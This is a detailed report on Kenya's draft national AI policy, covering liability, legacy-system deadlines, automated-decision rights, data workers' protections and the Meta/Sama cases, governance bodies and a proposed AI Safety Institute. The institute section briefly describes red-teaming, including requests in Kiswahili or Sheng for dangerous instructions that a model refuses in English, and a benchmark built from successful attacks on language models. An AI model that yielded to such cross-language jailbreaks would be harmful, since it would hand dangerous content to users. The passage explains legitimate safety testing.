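Some of the planned rules depend on what a system produces or is trained on, regardless of its risk tier. Issaias and Khaoma list transparency requirements for deepfakes and other synthetic media. They also expect rules on training data and on text-and-data mining (using software to analyse large collections of works). These rules are partly meant to protect Kenyan music, writing, languages and traditional knowledge. A company that trained a song generator on Kenyan recordings might therefore have extra duties even if the generator were classed as low-risk.

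### Who would be liable for harm

Future legislation would divide liability among developers, deployers, operators, vendors and users, and would also cover insurance and redress, according to Issaias and Khaoma. Several companies usually help build and run an AI system, so a person it harms may not be able to tell which of them made the mistake. Requirements to make systems explainable and auditable would help victims get evidence of what went wrong.

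The drafters have left it to the legislation to settle how to divide the liability, which is the hard part. Parliament could let a victim claim the full amount from any company at fault, which would then recover part of it from the others, or it could make each company pay only its own share. If a model misread a patient's scan, the patient would much prefer the first rule, because they could claim the full amount from a hospital in Nairobi without having to pursue a developer abroad. The hospital would prefer the second, since it may have had no say in how the model was built.

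CIPESA has asked for each party's responsibilities to be clearly defined so that people can get effective redress. The term "users" particularly needs defining. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner uses "AI user" for someone who operates a system under the authority of the organisation deploying it, such as a loan officer at a bank. If the policy's drafters meant the same thing, employees might worry about being personally liable for a model their employer chose.

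### Systems already in use

Operators of legacy systems would have to complete a "retrospective risk assessment" within two years of the policy taking effect, or three for high-risk systems, Khusoko reports. New systems would have to comply once the supporting regulations came into force.

The draft policy would give the most dangerous systems the longest deadline for assessment, possibly because they need more thorough assessments and hospitals or banks can't easily switch them off in the meantime. A harmful system could therefore run for up to three years before anyone had to examine it under the policy. An operator's deadline would also depend on its system's tier, which some operators might not know until they had done much of the assessment.

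A bigger difficulty is that the period for legacy systems would start with the policy, while the duties for new systems would start with the regulations. If Parliament took four years to pass an Act, both legacy deadlines would expire before any company had a legal duty to meet them. The government could still apply the deadlines to its own systems.

Similar companies could also face very different deadlines. An operator that launched a high-risk system the day before the policy took effect would have three years to assess it. If it launched a day later, the system would count as new, and the operator might have to comply in full on the day the regulations came into force. This could encourage companies to launch early, perhaps before they had tested their systems properly.

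Khusoko's summary also doesn't cover what happens when an operator updates a legacy system. Many companies retrain their models regularly, and after several rounds a model may have little in common with the original. Under existing data protection law, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner tells organisations to review their risk assessment before any material change and to treat a replacement system as a new one. The same rule would work here, because without it a company could keep a system's legacy status by calling every replacement an update.

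### Example: a lender's credit-scoring model

Credit scoring is one of the more common uses of AI in Kenyan finance. A Central Bank of Kenya survey found that half of lenders had not adopted AI and that 65% of those using it applied it to credit scoring, according to Business Daily's *Credit risk assessment tops AI use by Kenyan lenders*. That is about a third of all lenders. TechTrendsKE's *How AI Credit Risk Scoring in Kenya Is Changing Who Gets Loans* puts the use of AI for scoring at 80% of digital credit providers, 75% of microfinance banks and 45% of commercial banks. These are probably shares of the lenders that already use AI, since all three are higher than a third.

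Suppose a digital lender in Nairobi has used a scoring model since 2025. An Irish company built the model and runs it on servers in Ireland. The model scores applicants on their mobile-money history and automatically refuses those with low scores.

The policy would cover both companies, the lender because it deploys the system in Kenya and the Irish company because it supplies a system that a Kenyan business has bought and relies on. The policy sets no threshold for foreign companies, but that doesn't matter here because the Irish company knowingly sold its product to a Kenyan lender. If the Irish company rents its servers from a cloud provider, the policy might cover that provider too. The personal-use exemption doesn't apply, because lending is a business even when the loan is for personal use.

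The model would very likely be classed as high-risk. Ogada lists loan approvals among the uses with stricter controls, and the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner already treats credit scoring as high-risk. A high-risk rating would give the lender three years to complete its retrospective assessment, so if the policy took effect on 1 March 2027, the deadline would be 1 March 2030. If the final policy put the model in a lower tier, the deadline would be a year earlier, so the lender would be safer planning for 2029.

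The longer deadline helps the lender less than it seems to, because the Data Protection Act already applies to its model. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's guidance includes a very similar example about a fictional lender, Jua Kali Credit. The table compares what the draft would require of the lender with what the office expects now.

| Matter | Under the draft policy | Under data protection law now |
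| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | Within three years for a high-risk legacy system | Before deployment, with later reviews |
| Bias | Testing, and assessment by the safety institute for new systems | Testing before launch and regular bias audits |
| Audit | Independent audit | Regular audit by a qualified internal or independent auditor |
| Failures | Incident reporting and investigation | A register of AI incidents, and notification of personal data breaches |
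| Refused applicants | Ways to question or seek review of a decision | Human review, and the main scoring factors on request |
| Processing abroad | Kenyan law would govern data generated in Kenya, with possible hosting rules | A lawful basis and safeguards for sending data abroad |
| Liability | Divided among the companies by a future law | Fines and civil remedies for breaches of the Act |

A lender that already complies with the Act would meet much of what the policy requires. The policy would mainly add an outside auditor, reports to the authorities about failures other than data breaches, and a rule for sharing liability with the Irish developer. A lender that had ignored the Act couldn't use the three-year period as a defence, because the commissioner can already investigate and fine it.

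The existing guidance isn't entirely clear either. In one example, the commissioner's office criticises a lender for collecting contact lists and social media activity that it doesn't need to judge creditworthiness. In another, a lender scores applicants partly on "social metadata", and the office lists steps the lender must take but doesn't object to the data. The second lender may have shown that it needed the information, but the office doesn't mention this. The two examples give little help to a company deciding which data its model may use.

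The Nairobi lender would also need the Irish company's help to meet most of the new duties. An auditor would need the lender's repayment records, which show whether the scores were accurate, as well as the Irish company's training data and its knowledge of how the model works. If the present contract gives the lender no right to the Irish company's information, the lender would do better to ask for that right at the next renewal than to wait until a law sets a date.

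## Protections for the public and for data workers

The draft policy would protect people affected by automated decisions, such as an applicant refused by a lender's scoring model. They would get notice that a machine made the decision, an explanation of what it relied on, human review and redress. The draft would also set standards for the Kenyan workers who label training data for AI models or remove harmful posts from social media.

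### Why notice alone is not enough

According to Techpoint Africa, the drafters wrote that disclosure should not replace the right to an explanation, human review or redress. Otherwise, a company or ministry could claim to have met its obligations just by publishing a page about its software.

Suppose a widow in Kisumu applies for a welfare payment, and a government system refuses her because it has matched her with somebody else's business income. Each protection would do something different for her:

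1. **Notice** tells her that software took part in the decision.
2. **An explanation** tells her that the reason was her recorded income. A general description of how the system works would not reveal the mistake.
3. **Human review** lets an official compare the record with her papers and reverse the refusal.
4. **Redress** gets her the payments she missed in the meantime.

If she received only notice, she would know about the software but still have no money. Notice still matters, because people who don't know a machine was involved are unlikely to ask for the rest.

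Techpoint Africa describes the right to know about an automated system as part of the draft's approach to government services. It is less clear whether a private company would also have to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot. The drafters want human oversight of high-risk decisions that affect legal rights, health or public benefits. Issaias and Khaoma also list mechanisms for complaints and appeals, and safeguards against manipulative or deceptive AI. None of these accounts mentions a deadline for a review.

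### The existing right under the Data Protection Act

Kenyans already have some of these protections. Section 35 of the Data Protection Act protects a person from decisions "based solely on automated processing". CMS summarises the right as covering decisions that have legal effects for the person or significantly affect them.

In the AI guidance note of July 2026, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner explained how it interprets section 35. The Office treats decisions on credit, jobs, insurance, housing, healthcare, education and public services as potentially significant. The table compares this interpretation with the reported contents of the draft policy.

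| Protection | Data Protection Act, as the commissioner's office reads it | Draft policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | Organisations disclose their use of AI when they collect data, and tell people when a system has made a decision | People can know when they are dealing with an automated system, at least in government services |
| Explanation | A meaningful account of the decision's logic and consequences, on request | A right to an explanation that disclosure cannot replace |
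| Human review | A reviewer who has the authority to reverse or change the decision | Human oversight of high-risk decisions, apparently including those that are only partly automated |
| Redress | A complaint to the office, which can investigate and fine, and civil remedies | Complaints and appeals, with liability divided by a future law |

PPC Land's *Kenya forces impact assessments on recommendation engines and 7 other AI uses* describes the guidance note as a draft with no start date, and there is no report of a final version. The Act is in force regardless of the note, but the office could still change how it interprets the Act.

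The word "solely" is the main limit on the existing right. A bank could have an employee approve each refusal that its software recommends and then argue that a human made the decision. The commissioner's office tries to prevent this by defining an automated decision as one without "any meaningful human involvement". Approving a list of refusals without reading it probably wouldn't count as meaningful involvement, but it is less clear whether spending a minute on each file would. In its checklist for companies, the office goes further and expects human review wherever AI "significantly" contributes to a decision. This is sensible but seems to go beyond the Act's wording, so a company might challenge it in court.

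The note is also unclear on whether the law bans fully automated decisions or only lets people challenge them. In one passage, the office tells organisations not to make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement. In a later example, a hospital's system automatically defers patients it ranks as low priority. The office faults the hospital for not telling a patient, not giving access to the data and not offering a review, but it doesn't object to the automatic deferral. The note's discussion of section 35 also leaves out the Act's exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by another law or made with the person's consent. A digital lender would probably rely on the contract exception, which would leave a rejected applicant with a right to have the decision reconsidered.

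The office interprets personal data to include scores and predictions about a person, even though the person never supplied them. Someone refused a loan can therefore ask to see the score as well as the mobile-money records behind it, and can have the result reviewed if the records were wrong.

The policy would add the most protection where data protection law doesn't apply. For example, its plans for complaints and redress could cover a farmer whose crop failed after bad advice from an AI system that used no personal data. The plans could also settle the dispute over the word "solely" if Parliament wrote human oversight of partly automated decisions into the future Act. Until then, most people's practical option is to complain to the commissioner's office, which accepts complaints about a missing explanation or the lack of any human review.

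### The Worldcoin ruling

Critics of the draft often cite the case of Worldcoin, a project co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI. Worldcoin offered Kenyans cryptocurrency for scans of their irises, which it used to check that each account belonged to a different person. The government suspended the project in August 2023. In May 2025 the High Court ruled against Worldcoin and ordered it to delete the data.

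The court found that Worldcoin had processed iris data from hundreds of thousands of Kenyans without a data protection impact assessment, according to Kambua in *CIPESA Weighs in on Kenya's Draft Guidance Notes on AI*. Section 31 of the Data Protection Act requires this assessment before any high-risk processing.

CIPESA draws on the case to argue that checks should come before deployment. The argument is particularly strong for biometric data, because people can't replace their irises as they would a stolen password, and a court that rules almost two years after the scanning stopped can't be sure that every copy will be deleted.

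But Worldcoin broke a rule that Kenya already had. The failure was that nobody made the company produce an assessment before it began scanning. Another duty to write an assessment might have made little difference if the company could keep the document in its own files. Even under the July guidance note, companies are to keep the assessment for inspection and consult the office beforehand only where high risks remain.

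CIPESA's more specific proposal would deal with this by requiring companies to register with the commissioner's office and submit their assessments before they process any biometric data. The office would need enough staff to read the assessments, or registration would become a formality. The draft policy similarly plans for the Kenya AI Safety Institute to examine high-risk systems before wide deployment, which might have caught Worldcoin if the institute had treated iris recognition as high-risk AI.

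The guidance note requires an impact assessment, and either explicit consent or a basis in statute, for biometric recognition in general. Its ban on biometric surveillance without legal authority covers only real-time surveillance. CIPESA also says that this leaves the later analysis of stored face or iris images unregulated, which is too strong because the general requirements still apply. However, the note treats searches of stored images more leniently than live surveillance, though the risk to privacy can be just as great.

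### The proposed standards for data workers

The draft's standards would cover data annotators and content moderators, who review posts and remove those that break a platform's rules. Kenya has become a centre for both kinds of work because it has many English speakers and labour is cheap. Most of these workers are employees of outsourcing firms, whose clients have included Meta and OpenAI.

Mwanaspoti's *AI giants face new minimum pay, mental healthcare rule in Kenya* quotes the draft at some length. The drafters wrote that existing frameworks give "insufficient safeguards for mental wellbeing, transparency, and employer accountability". They propose several remedies:

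- **Pay.** A "fair-pay-reference framework" would set benchmarks for annotation, moderation and the checking of AI output, and employers would report their pay against them.
- **Mental health.** Workers would have access to psychological support.
- **Harmful material.** Employers would owe a duty of care that includes safeguards against exposure to it.
- **Contracts and complaints.** Guidelines would set minimum standards for written contracts and ways to raise grievances.
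- **Surveillance.** Employers could monitor workers only to a proportionate extent.

ITWeb Africa's *Kenya sets standards for AI workers* reports that the standards would cover foreign companies that commission work through outsourcing partners, and that employers would have to protect workers from "prolonged" exposure to disturbing material. Neither outlet gives a limit in hours, so a future regulator would have to decide how much exposure counts as prolonged.

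Some coverage makes the proposals sound firmer than they are. Techpoint Africa calls the duty-of-care standards "binding", but Issaias and Khaoma say the draft creates no binding obligations. Mwanaspoti promises a minimum pay rule in its headline, but the provisions it describes are only a benchmark and a duty to disclose. On that description, a company could pay less than the benchmark as long as it reported doing so. Publicity might still push wages up, particularly if the government published the figures by company.

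The level of the benchmark is also undecided. The drafters want to calibrate it "against international rates for equivalent work". Mwanaspoti reports that some Kenyan moderators earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour, compared with averages of $21 to $27 in the United States. Matching American pay would mean raising wages at least fivefold, which seems unlikely. A benchmark adjusted for Nairobi's lower cost of living could be much closer to current pay.

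Employers' main argument against higher pay is that it would harm the local economy. Leila Janah, the late founder of the outsourcing firm Sama, said that paying people substantially more would "distort local labor markets". A more serious worry is that clients can move the work to another country. In April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 job cuts in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). There is no sign that wages caused the loss, but the cuts show how many jobs can depend on one client. Kenya would be in a stronger position if other countries that do this work, such as India and the Philippines, adopted similar standards.

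Better rules on mental health care should be easier to defend than a fivefold pay rise, because counselling costs far less and the evidence of harm is considerable. ITWeb Africa cites a study linked to KICTANet in which 27% of the moderators surveyed reported significant distress, including anxiety and post-traumatic stress. In one of the court cases, the psychiatrist Ian Kanyanya examined 140 former moderators. News Central's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health* reports that many still showed signs of post-traumatic stress disorder or major depression about a year after leaving the job. These moderators were suing over their health, so they were probably worse off than the average moderator. The survey is a better guide to how common the problem is, although some of the workers surveyed might have been distressed for other reasons.

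### The court cases against Meta and Sama

Three groups of claims lie behind the proposals. All of them concern workers whom Sama employed on Meta's behalf.

| Claimants | Main allegations | Latest reported step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daniel Motaung, who sued in May 2022 | Misleading recruitment, forced labour, poor mental health support and union-busting | The labour court postponed a ruling in February 2026 |
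| About 185 moderators, who sued in 2023 | Unfair dismissal, blacklisting, low pay and psychological harm | The Court of Appeal let the case go ahead in September 2024 |
| 30 former workers, whose suit became public in August 2026 | Forced exposure to sexual and violent footage, gagging agreements and unfair dismissal | No ruling reported |

Sama recruited Motaung from South Africa in 2019. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)* records his claim that the job advertisements used terms such as "call centre agents" and did not warn of disturbing content. Doctors later diagnosed him with post-traumatic stress disorder and severe depression. Sama dismissed him soon after he tried to form a trade union. Sama denies his allegations and says it dismissed him for bullying and coercing colleagues.

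The larger case began when Sama stopped moderating content for Meta and Majorel took over the work. The moderators allege that Meta told Majorel not to hire anyone who had worked for Sama, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. They want $1.6 billion in compensation, and settlement talks stalled in October 2023, according to TechCabal's *Meta's ex-content moderators seek $1.6 billion in compensation in Kenya*. The labour court issued temporary orders to stop the redundancies and continue salary payments. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *Checking on the Progress of Content Moderators in Africa* said that Sama and Meta had violated those orders. ITWeb Africa also reports an order for Meta to provide medical and psychological care.

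The newest claim covers AI training as well as content moderation. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) describes workers who labelled video from Meta's smart glasses. One says that everything on his screen on the first day was sexual, and that the company gave him a non-disclosure agreement to sign when he protested. He lost his job on 30 April 2026 and believes that Sama wanted to silence complaints. The Meta contract ended that month, which is a simpler explanation for the dismissal but has no bearing on his complaints about the work. The reported total of Sh3.6 billion is also inconsistent with Sh100 million for each of 30 people, which would be Sh3 billion.

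The workers say that their non-disclosure agreements bar them from ever talking about what they saw, and one exit form bound them for five years. A company's internal complaints procedure is of limited use if a worker can't describe the problem to a lawyer, a union or an inspector. The drafters' call for "transparent contracting practices" might cover such agreements, but an explicit exception for reports about health and working conditions would be safer.

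Meta mainly argues that it never employed these workers and can't be sued in Kenya because it isn't registered there. Motaung's lawyers reply that Sama was Meta's agent, since Sama's staff used Facebook's internal systems and Meta's software tracked their screen time. The labour court ruled in February 2023 that Motaung could sue Meta in Kenya, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals in both of the older cases. Those rulings let the cases continue but didn't decide whether Meta owes anyone money. No final judgment had been reported in any of the three cases by early December 2026, more than four years after Motaung sued.

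A clear law could spare future workers much of that delay. If the Act stated that a company commissioning moderation shares the duty of care, workers would not first have to prove that the company was really their employer. In November, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reported that The Oversight Lab, a human rights group that works on African technology, is asking for tighter regulation of outsourcing, investigations and compensation.

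Enforcement would still be a problem. Joan Kinyua, who speaks for data workers in Kenya, told the AI Now Institute that there is "no body to make sure the laws are enforced". Labour inspectors would need the power to see pay records and check how much disturbing material each worker reviews, but those records may be stored on a client's servers abroad.

CIPESA supports stronger labour standards, and the draft already contains most of what it wants. It also asks for two things beyond the draft: that data workers take part in high-level policy discussions, and that the commissioner's office protect the data employers collect about their performance. The office's guidance note already lists AI monitoring of employees as high-risk and requires human review when AI recommends a dismissal, contrary to Kambua's claim that the note's obligations focus entirely on end users. Annotators and moderators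 would benefit from those rules, but the note doesn't name them or cover foreign clients that may hold the data.

### Rights assessments, deepfakes and elections

CIPESA has demanded compulsory human rights and gender impact assessments, which would widen the assessments the draft already plans for high-risk systems. A technical assessment of a photo-editing app might show that it worked well and kept its data secure. A gender assessment would also cover whether men could use the app to make fake nude pictures of women they knew, and what the company could do to stop them. According to Kambua, CIPESA pointed out in its submission on the draft policy that deepfakes, harassment and disinformation disproportionately harm women and other vulnerable groups.

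The draft's planned protections for vulnerable groups only partly meet this demand. The drafters could easily meet the rest by listing the rights that every assessment must cover.

The draft goes further on deepfakes. The transparency rules that Issaias and Khaoma list would probably mean labels or hidden marks that identify AI-generated content. These would help with honest advertisers and large AI companies, but much less with someone who uses a freely available model to fake a candidate's voice and doesn't intend to label it. The AI Bill would make some deepfakes a crime, which is a better answer to deliberate deception if the police can find the person responsible.

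The largest gap is in elections, for which the published summaries of the draft describe no specific rules. CIPESA asked for stronger oversight of AI in campaigns, political advertising and content moderation. The guidance note has the same gap, and CIPESA wants the office to add voter micro-targeting (using voters' data to send different messages to small groups) and synthetic political media to its list of high-risk uses. Kambua points out that major data protection laws treat political opinion as sensitive data. The Kenyan definition quoted in the note covers "belief" and "conscience" but doesn't mention political opinion, so a campaign could argue that its records of party support need no special protection.

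The note does better on social media feeds, another of CIPESA's concerns, because it requires an impact assessment for the recommendation systems of consumer platforms. That could make a platform examine how its feed profiles voters, but wouldn't necessarily help it spot false claims in Kiswahili or Kikuyu. CIPESA found that the major platforms had built their AI moderation largely for the Global North.

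Kenya's next general election is in August 2027. The Cabinet has not yet adopted the policy, and Parliament would then have to pass an Act, so new binding rules are unlikely to be in place before the campaign. The commissioner's office could act sooner by adding political uses to its guidance, because it would be interpreting a law already in force.

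## The bodies that would run the policy

The drafting committee proposed a "hybrid" model, in which a few central bodies would set direction and many existing organisations would carry out the policy. CIPIT lists a steering committee, a Council created by statute, a secretariat in the ICT ministry, technical working groups, and "sectoral and county-level actors". The drafters also want a Kenya AI Safety Institute to test AI systems. There is no sign that any of these new bodies had begun work by early December 2026.

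### Who would do what

| Body | Reported role | Members | What it needs to start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steering committee | Strategic coordination at the highest level | Not reported | Probably only a government decision |
| AI Council | Strategic direction, and coordination of ministries, regulators, universities and companies | Not reported | An Act of Parliament |
| Secretariat | Day-to-day coordination, technical support and tracking of results | Presumably ministry staff | A decision by the ministry |
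| Technical working groups | Probably advice on particular subjects | Not reported | A government decision |
| Regulators, ministries and counties | Carrying out the policy within their existing mandates | Existing staff | Money and training |
| Kenya AI Safety Institute | Testing models and tracking incidents | Not reported | A budget, and an Act if it is to have compulsory powers |

Accounts of the draft differ on which body would be in charge. Kambua describes the steering committee as "the top decision-making level", while Khusoko reports that the Council would set strategic direction. Techpoint Africa reports that both would handle strategic coordination. The secretariat would probably serve the Council, which would probably answer to the steering committee, but none of the three accounts sets out reporting lines.

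The secretariat could be more powerful than it sounds. Its staff would work on the policy every day, while members of the Council and steering committee would probably meet a few times a year and rely on papers the staff had written. The secretariat would also track results, so the ministry would be measuring the success of its own policy.

The Council would take longest to set up. According to Kambua, the future Act would establish it and define its powers. Whitehead reported on 4 December that a Senate committee wants AI legislation to wait for the policy. The Council therefore can't open until the Cabinet has adopted the policy and Parliament has passed an Act. The ministry could run the other bodies for years before then, and the Council might inherit their habits and decisions.

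Existing regulators would keep their current responsibilities. A digital lender, for example, already deals with the Central Bank over its licence and with the data protection commissioner over its customers' information. Under the draft, it would also deal with the safety institute over its scoring model. If the institute found the model biased but the Central Bank was satisfied with it, the Council could bring the two together, but its power to coordinate would not let it overrule either of them.

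Techweez (2026), a Kenyan technology news site, raised a similar worry about the AI Commissioner proposed in the Senate. It warned that a third regulator without clear boundaries would cause delays and give companies conflicting instructions. A Council that only coordinates is less likely to cause these problems.

Kenya's 47 counties come last on the list, but they run most public hospitals and clinics and advise farmers, so they would buy many of the AI systems that the government wants to promote. The constitution treats them as a distinct level of government, so a national Council couldn't simply give them orders. Seats for county governors on the steering committee would help, particularly since the reported members of the drafting committee include no county government.

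### The public register of government AI systems

Techpoint Africa reports that the steering committee and the Council would maintain a central public register of AI systems that government bodies have deployed. In practice, the secretariat would probably keep it up to date.

The register could make the draft's other protections easier to use. A woman whose welfare claim was rejected could look up whether the office used software to assess claims, who supplied it and where to complain. A journalist could check whether the same supplier's software was used to make decisions in other programmes. For this to work, each entry would need at least the system's purpose, its owner, its supplier, a summary of its risk assessment and a contact for complaints. The published summaries of the draft don't list the required fields.

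CIPESA wants independent checks on companies' disclosures about energy, water, emissions and electronic waste, with the verified figures added to the register, according to Kambua. This would extend the register beyond government systems if the figures also covered private data centres.

Limiting the register to deployed systems is a weakness because it leaves out those an agency is still planning to buy, when changing course would be cheapest. The police and intelligence services may also ask for exemptions, which the drafters should limit to sensitive details so that the existence of each system stays public.

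Agencies may also fail to fill in the register. Britain made similar records compulsory for central government departments in 2024, but departments were slow to publish them. Kenya could avoid this by refusing to pay a supplier until its system is in the register.

### The Cabinet committee of 30 June

President William Ruto's Cabinet set up the Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence three weeks before the ministry opened the draft policy for comment. According to the Cabinet's dispatch, reported in The Star's *Cabinet establishes AI committee to drive artificial intelligence agenda* (2026), the committee will coordinate AI policy across government, oversee the development of governance frameworks, and promote innovation, productivity, better public services and jobs. CIPIT adds that the committee could settle disputes between ministries over mandates and resources.

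| | Technical committee | Cabinet committee | Proposed steering committee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Created | January 2026 | 30 June 2026 | Not yet |
| Members | Experts from academia, civil society, government and startups | Presumably Cabinet secretaries | Not reported |
| Main task | Writing the policy | Steering the Strategy and coordinating AI policy | Coordinating the policy once the Cabinet adopts it |
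| Lifespan | Probably until the policy is final | Permanent, unless the government dissolves it | Not reported |

Ministers on the Cabinet committee decide what the government will do, while the experts on the technical committee only recommend a text. The Cabinet committee is harder to distinguish from the steering committee, because both would coordinate ministries from the top. The drafters may well have designed the steering committee before the Cabinet committee existed.

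If both bodies are set up, a ministry that loses an argument in one could take it to the other. Suppose the health and ICT ministries both wanted to run an AI diagnosis programme in rural clinics. The steering committee might give it to the health ministry, and the ICT ministry could then ask the Cabinet committee to reconsider.

The government could avoid this by making the Cabinet committee the steering committee, which would be simple and would put people who control budgets in charge. But outsiders don't normally sit on Cabinet committees, so the merger would probably rule out the civil society seats CIPESA requested. Keeping both committees would also work if the Cabinet committee handled only money and disputes between ministers, and a broader steering committee supervised the policy itself.

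It is also unclear how long the Cabinet committee will last, because a president can reorganise Cabinet committees at will and Kenya holds an election in August 2027. A Council created by statute would be much harder to abolish.

### What the Kenya AI Safety Institute would do

Techpoint Africa describes the proposed institute as "an independent technical centre of excellence" with four functions:

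- **Model testing** means running a system on realistic tasks and measuring its errors. For example, the institute could give software that detects tuberculosis a set of X-rays from Kenyan clinics, whose machines and patients may differ from those in the training data.
- **Red-teaming** means deliberately trying to make a model fail. A tester might ask in Kiswahili, or in the Nairobi slang Sheng, for dangerous instructions that the model refuses to give in English.
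- **Benchmarking** means giving many models the same questions and scoring them by the same rules, so that a buyer can compare products or check whether an update has made one worse.
- **Incident tracking** means collecting reports of failures after release and looking for patterns.

Work on one of these functions contributes to the others. The *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, from the mobile industry's trade body GSMA, is built from testers' successful attacks on language models. Several language models judged each attack on a 20-point scale, with criteria including whether the tested model had really failed and whether the attack was specific to an African culture. An attack also had to work consistently under controlled conditions. The final set covers risks such as misinformation, unsafe medical advice, hate speech and financial harm.

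The institute could borrow much of this method, with some care. Language models are often weaker in African languages, so a model used as a judge may miss the same problem as the model being tested. The consistency rule removes flukes, but it could also exclude failures that happen once in a thousand conversations, which a chatbot with a million users would still produce many times.

Incident tracking would probably bring the quickest benefits. For example, a nurse might notice that a Kiswahili chatbot her county bought for pregnant women has recommended an unsafe dose of a medicine. The institute could reproduce the mistake, check whether it also occurs in English, and use the public register to find other counties with the same product. Without a central body, each county might have to discover the problem for itself.

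The institute would need to coordinate with offices that already collect reports. If hackers had used the chatbot to steal patients' records, the county might also have to notify the data protection commissioner and the national cybersecurity response team. A single form that went to all three would save time and make the county less likely to forget one.

Ogada also gives the institute the job of assessing high-risk systems before they are widely deployed. That could mean assessing hundreds of lending, hiring and medical systems, far more work than studying a few popular models. It also raises the question of whether the institute could block a launch. A centre of excellence normally gives advice. If the institute could stop a product, it would be a regulator and would need legal powers, deadlines and a way for companies to appeal.

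A small institute would be wise to leave most routine assessments to private auditors, whom the draft already covers as "AI assurance providers". The institute could set the tests, check a sample of the auditors' work and examine the riskiest systems itself.

### Staff, money and access to models

Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* lists what a country needs for this work, including skilled researchers, evidence about AI's local effects, and evaluation platforms and methods. Kenya's institute would also need people who know the subjects it tests, such as nurses and loan officers, and fluent speakers of several Kenyan languages.

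For example, a benchmark with 2,000 questions, each in five languages, would produce 100,000 answers if given to ten models. Software could grade most of them. If people checked one answer in 20 and spent two minutes on each, checking would take one person about 170 hours, or roughly a month. That is manageable, but the institute would have to repeat the work for each major new model, and somebody would first have to write and translate the questions.

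Recruiting engineers may be harder, because they can earn much more at private companies or abroad. Kambua reports that CIPESA asked the government to invest in keeping talent as well as training it.

The published summaries of the draft give no budget for the institute. In 2023 Britain put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became the British equivalent. Kenya would need far less, because the British institute studies the most dangerous abilities of the newest models, while Kenya's could concentrate on local languages and products that Kenyans use. As a rough illustration, employing 30 specialists at an average cost of Sh6 million each would take Sh180 million (about $1.4 million) a year, excluding offices and computers.

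Even that sum would need funding every year. The Strategy is still unfunded, according to *Kenya AI Public Administration Deals Signed In New York, No Money Yet* (Diarra, 2026). Khusoko mentions that the draft proposes new funding mechanisms but doesn't describe them. Foreign donors could pay for the first years, though an institute that relied on them could lose its staff when a grant ended. Fees from the companies it tests would be steadier but could make it reluctant to upset them.

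Access to models is a smaller obstacle than it first appears. Techweez argues that Kenya's regulators have no way to make American AI companies show their code to auditors. This is largely true at present, but testers can learn a great deal without the code:

| Access | How Kenya could get it | What it allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary use of a model | Pay for it like any customer | Red-teaming, benchmarks and tests in Kenyan languages |
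| A downloadable model | Download it and rent or buy computers | Closer study, including of modified versions |
| A model before release, or with some safeguards removed | An agreement with the developer | Early warning, and tests of what the model could do in the wrong hands |
| A system that a Kenyan organisation uses | A contract term or a legal duty on that organisation | Checks against real decisions, such as loan refusals |

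The government has the most leverage over the systems it buys. Ministries and counties could refuse to sign a contract unless the supplier let the institute test the product. The future Act could require private Kenyan lenders and hospitals to hand over their records, even if it couldn't force an American developer to do so.

Kenya could also share the work of testing AI with its neighbours. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* argues that Africa's 54 countries probably cannot each build a sophisticated testing institute, and that regional cooperation may be the most realistic option. The argument is persuasive for expensive tests of the newest models, which would give much the same results in Nairobi as in Kampala. It is weaker for tests of Kenyan languages or a Kenyan lender's software, which a regional institute might never carry out.

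Other African countries are already setting up their own bodies. Omelo reports in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* that Eswatini has launched an AI standards centre that aims to reduce dependence on external assessments. If national centres recognised each other's tests, a company wouldn't have to pay for the same assessment in every country.

### Kenya's international work on AI safety

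Kenya joined the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at its launch in the United States in November 2024. Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* reports that Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, represented the country. Kenya was the only African founding member, and it had no AI safety institute of its own when it joined.

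Membership gives Kenya contact with governments that have more experience of testing. Tech Policy Press calls Kenya's participation an encouraging first step but argues that the country still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported systems, contribute benchmarks and run independent tests. The proposed institute would supply that capacity if the government funded it properly.

Kenyans also have access to scientific advice from abroad. Kenya was among the countries whose representatives advised on the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI's abilities and risks. *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* (Kimaiyo, 2026) describes a meeting at Daystar University where policymakers and academics heard the main findings of the 2026 edition. The institute can learn from such reports which dangers to look for, but not how often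 they occur in Kenya.

In September 2026 Thigo announced that Kenya was working with other countries on a declaration about cooperation on AI safety. Australia and Britain are among the countries involved. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reports a particular focus on protecting children, a subject Ruto had discussed with President Emmanuel Macron of France at a summit in Nairobi.

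Governments would still have to run tests after making a declaration, and child safety would be a good subject for the first joint ones. Governments that disagree about regulation can mostly agree that a chatbot shouldn't encourage a child to self-harm. Several African countries could put the same questions to popular chatbots in their own languages and publish the results together.

Kenya's diplomacy on AI is more developed than its institutions at home. It led the countries that adopted the first global resolution linking AI governance with environmental sustainability, at the UN Environment Assembly in December 2025, according to The Standard's *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules*. The government risks making commitments abroad that no public body in Kenya has the staff to carry out.

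### The declaration with Anthropic

On 22 September 2026 Kenya signed a joint declaration with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Capital FM's *Kenya, Anthropic sign framework for responsible AI cooperation* (2026) reports that the declaration covers skills, research, public-sector uses of AI, AI safety and evaluation, and applications in education and health. Abraham Korir Sing'Oei, the principal secretary for foreign affairs, signed for Kenya, and Elizabeth Kelly signed for Anthropic. Kelly had been the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, which helped launch the international network.

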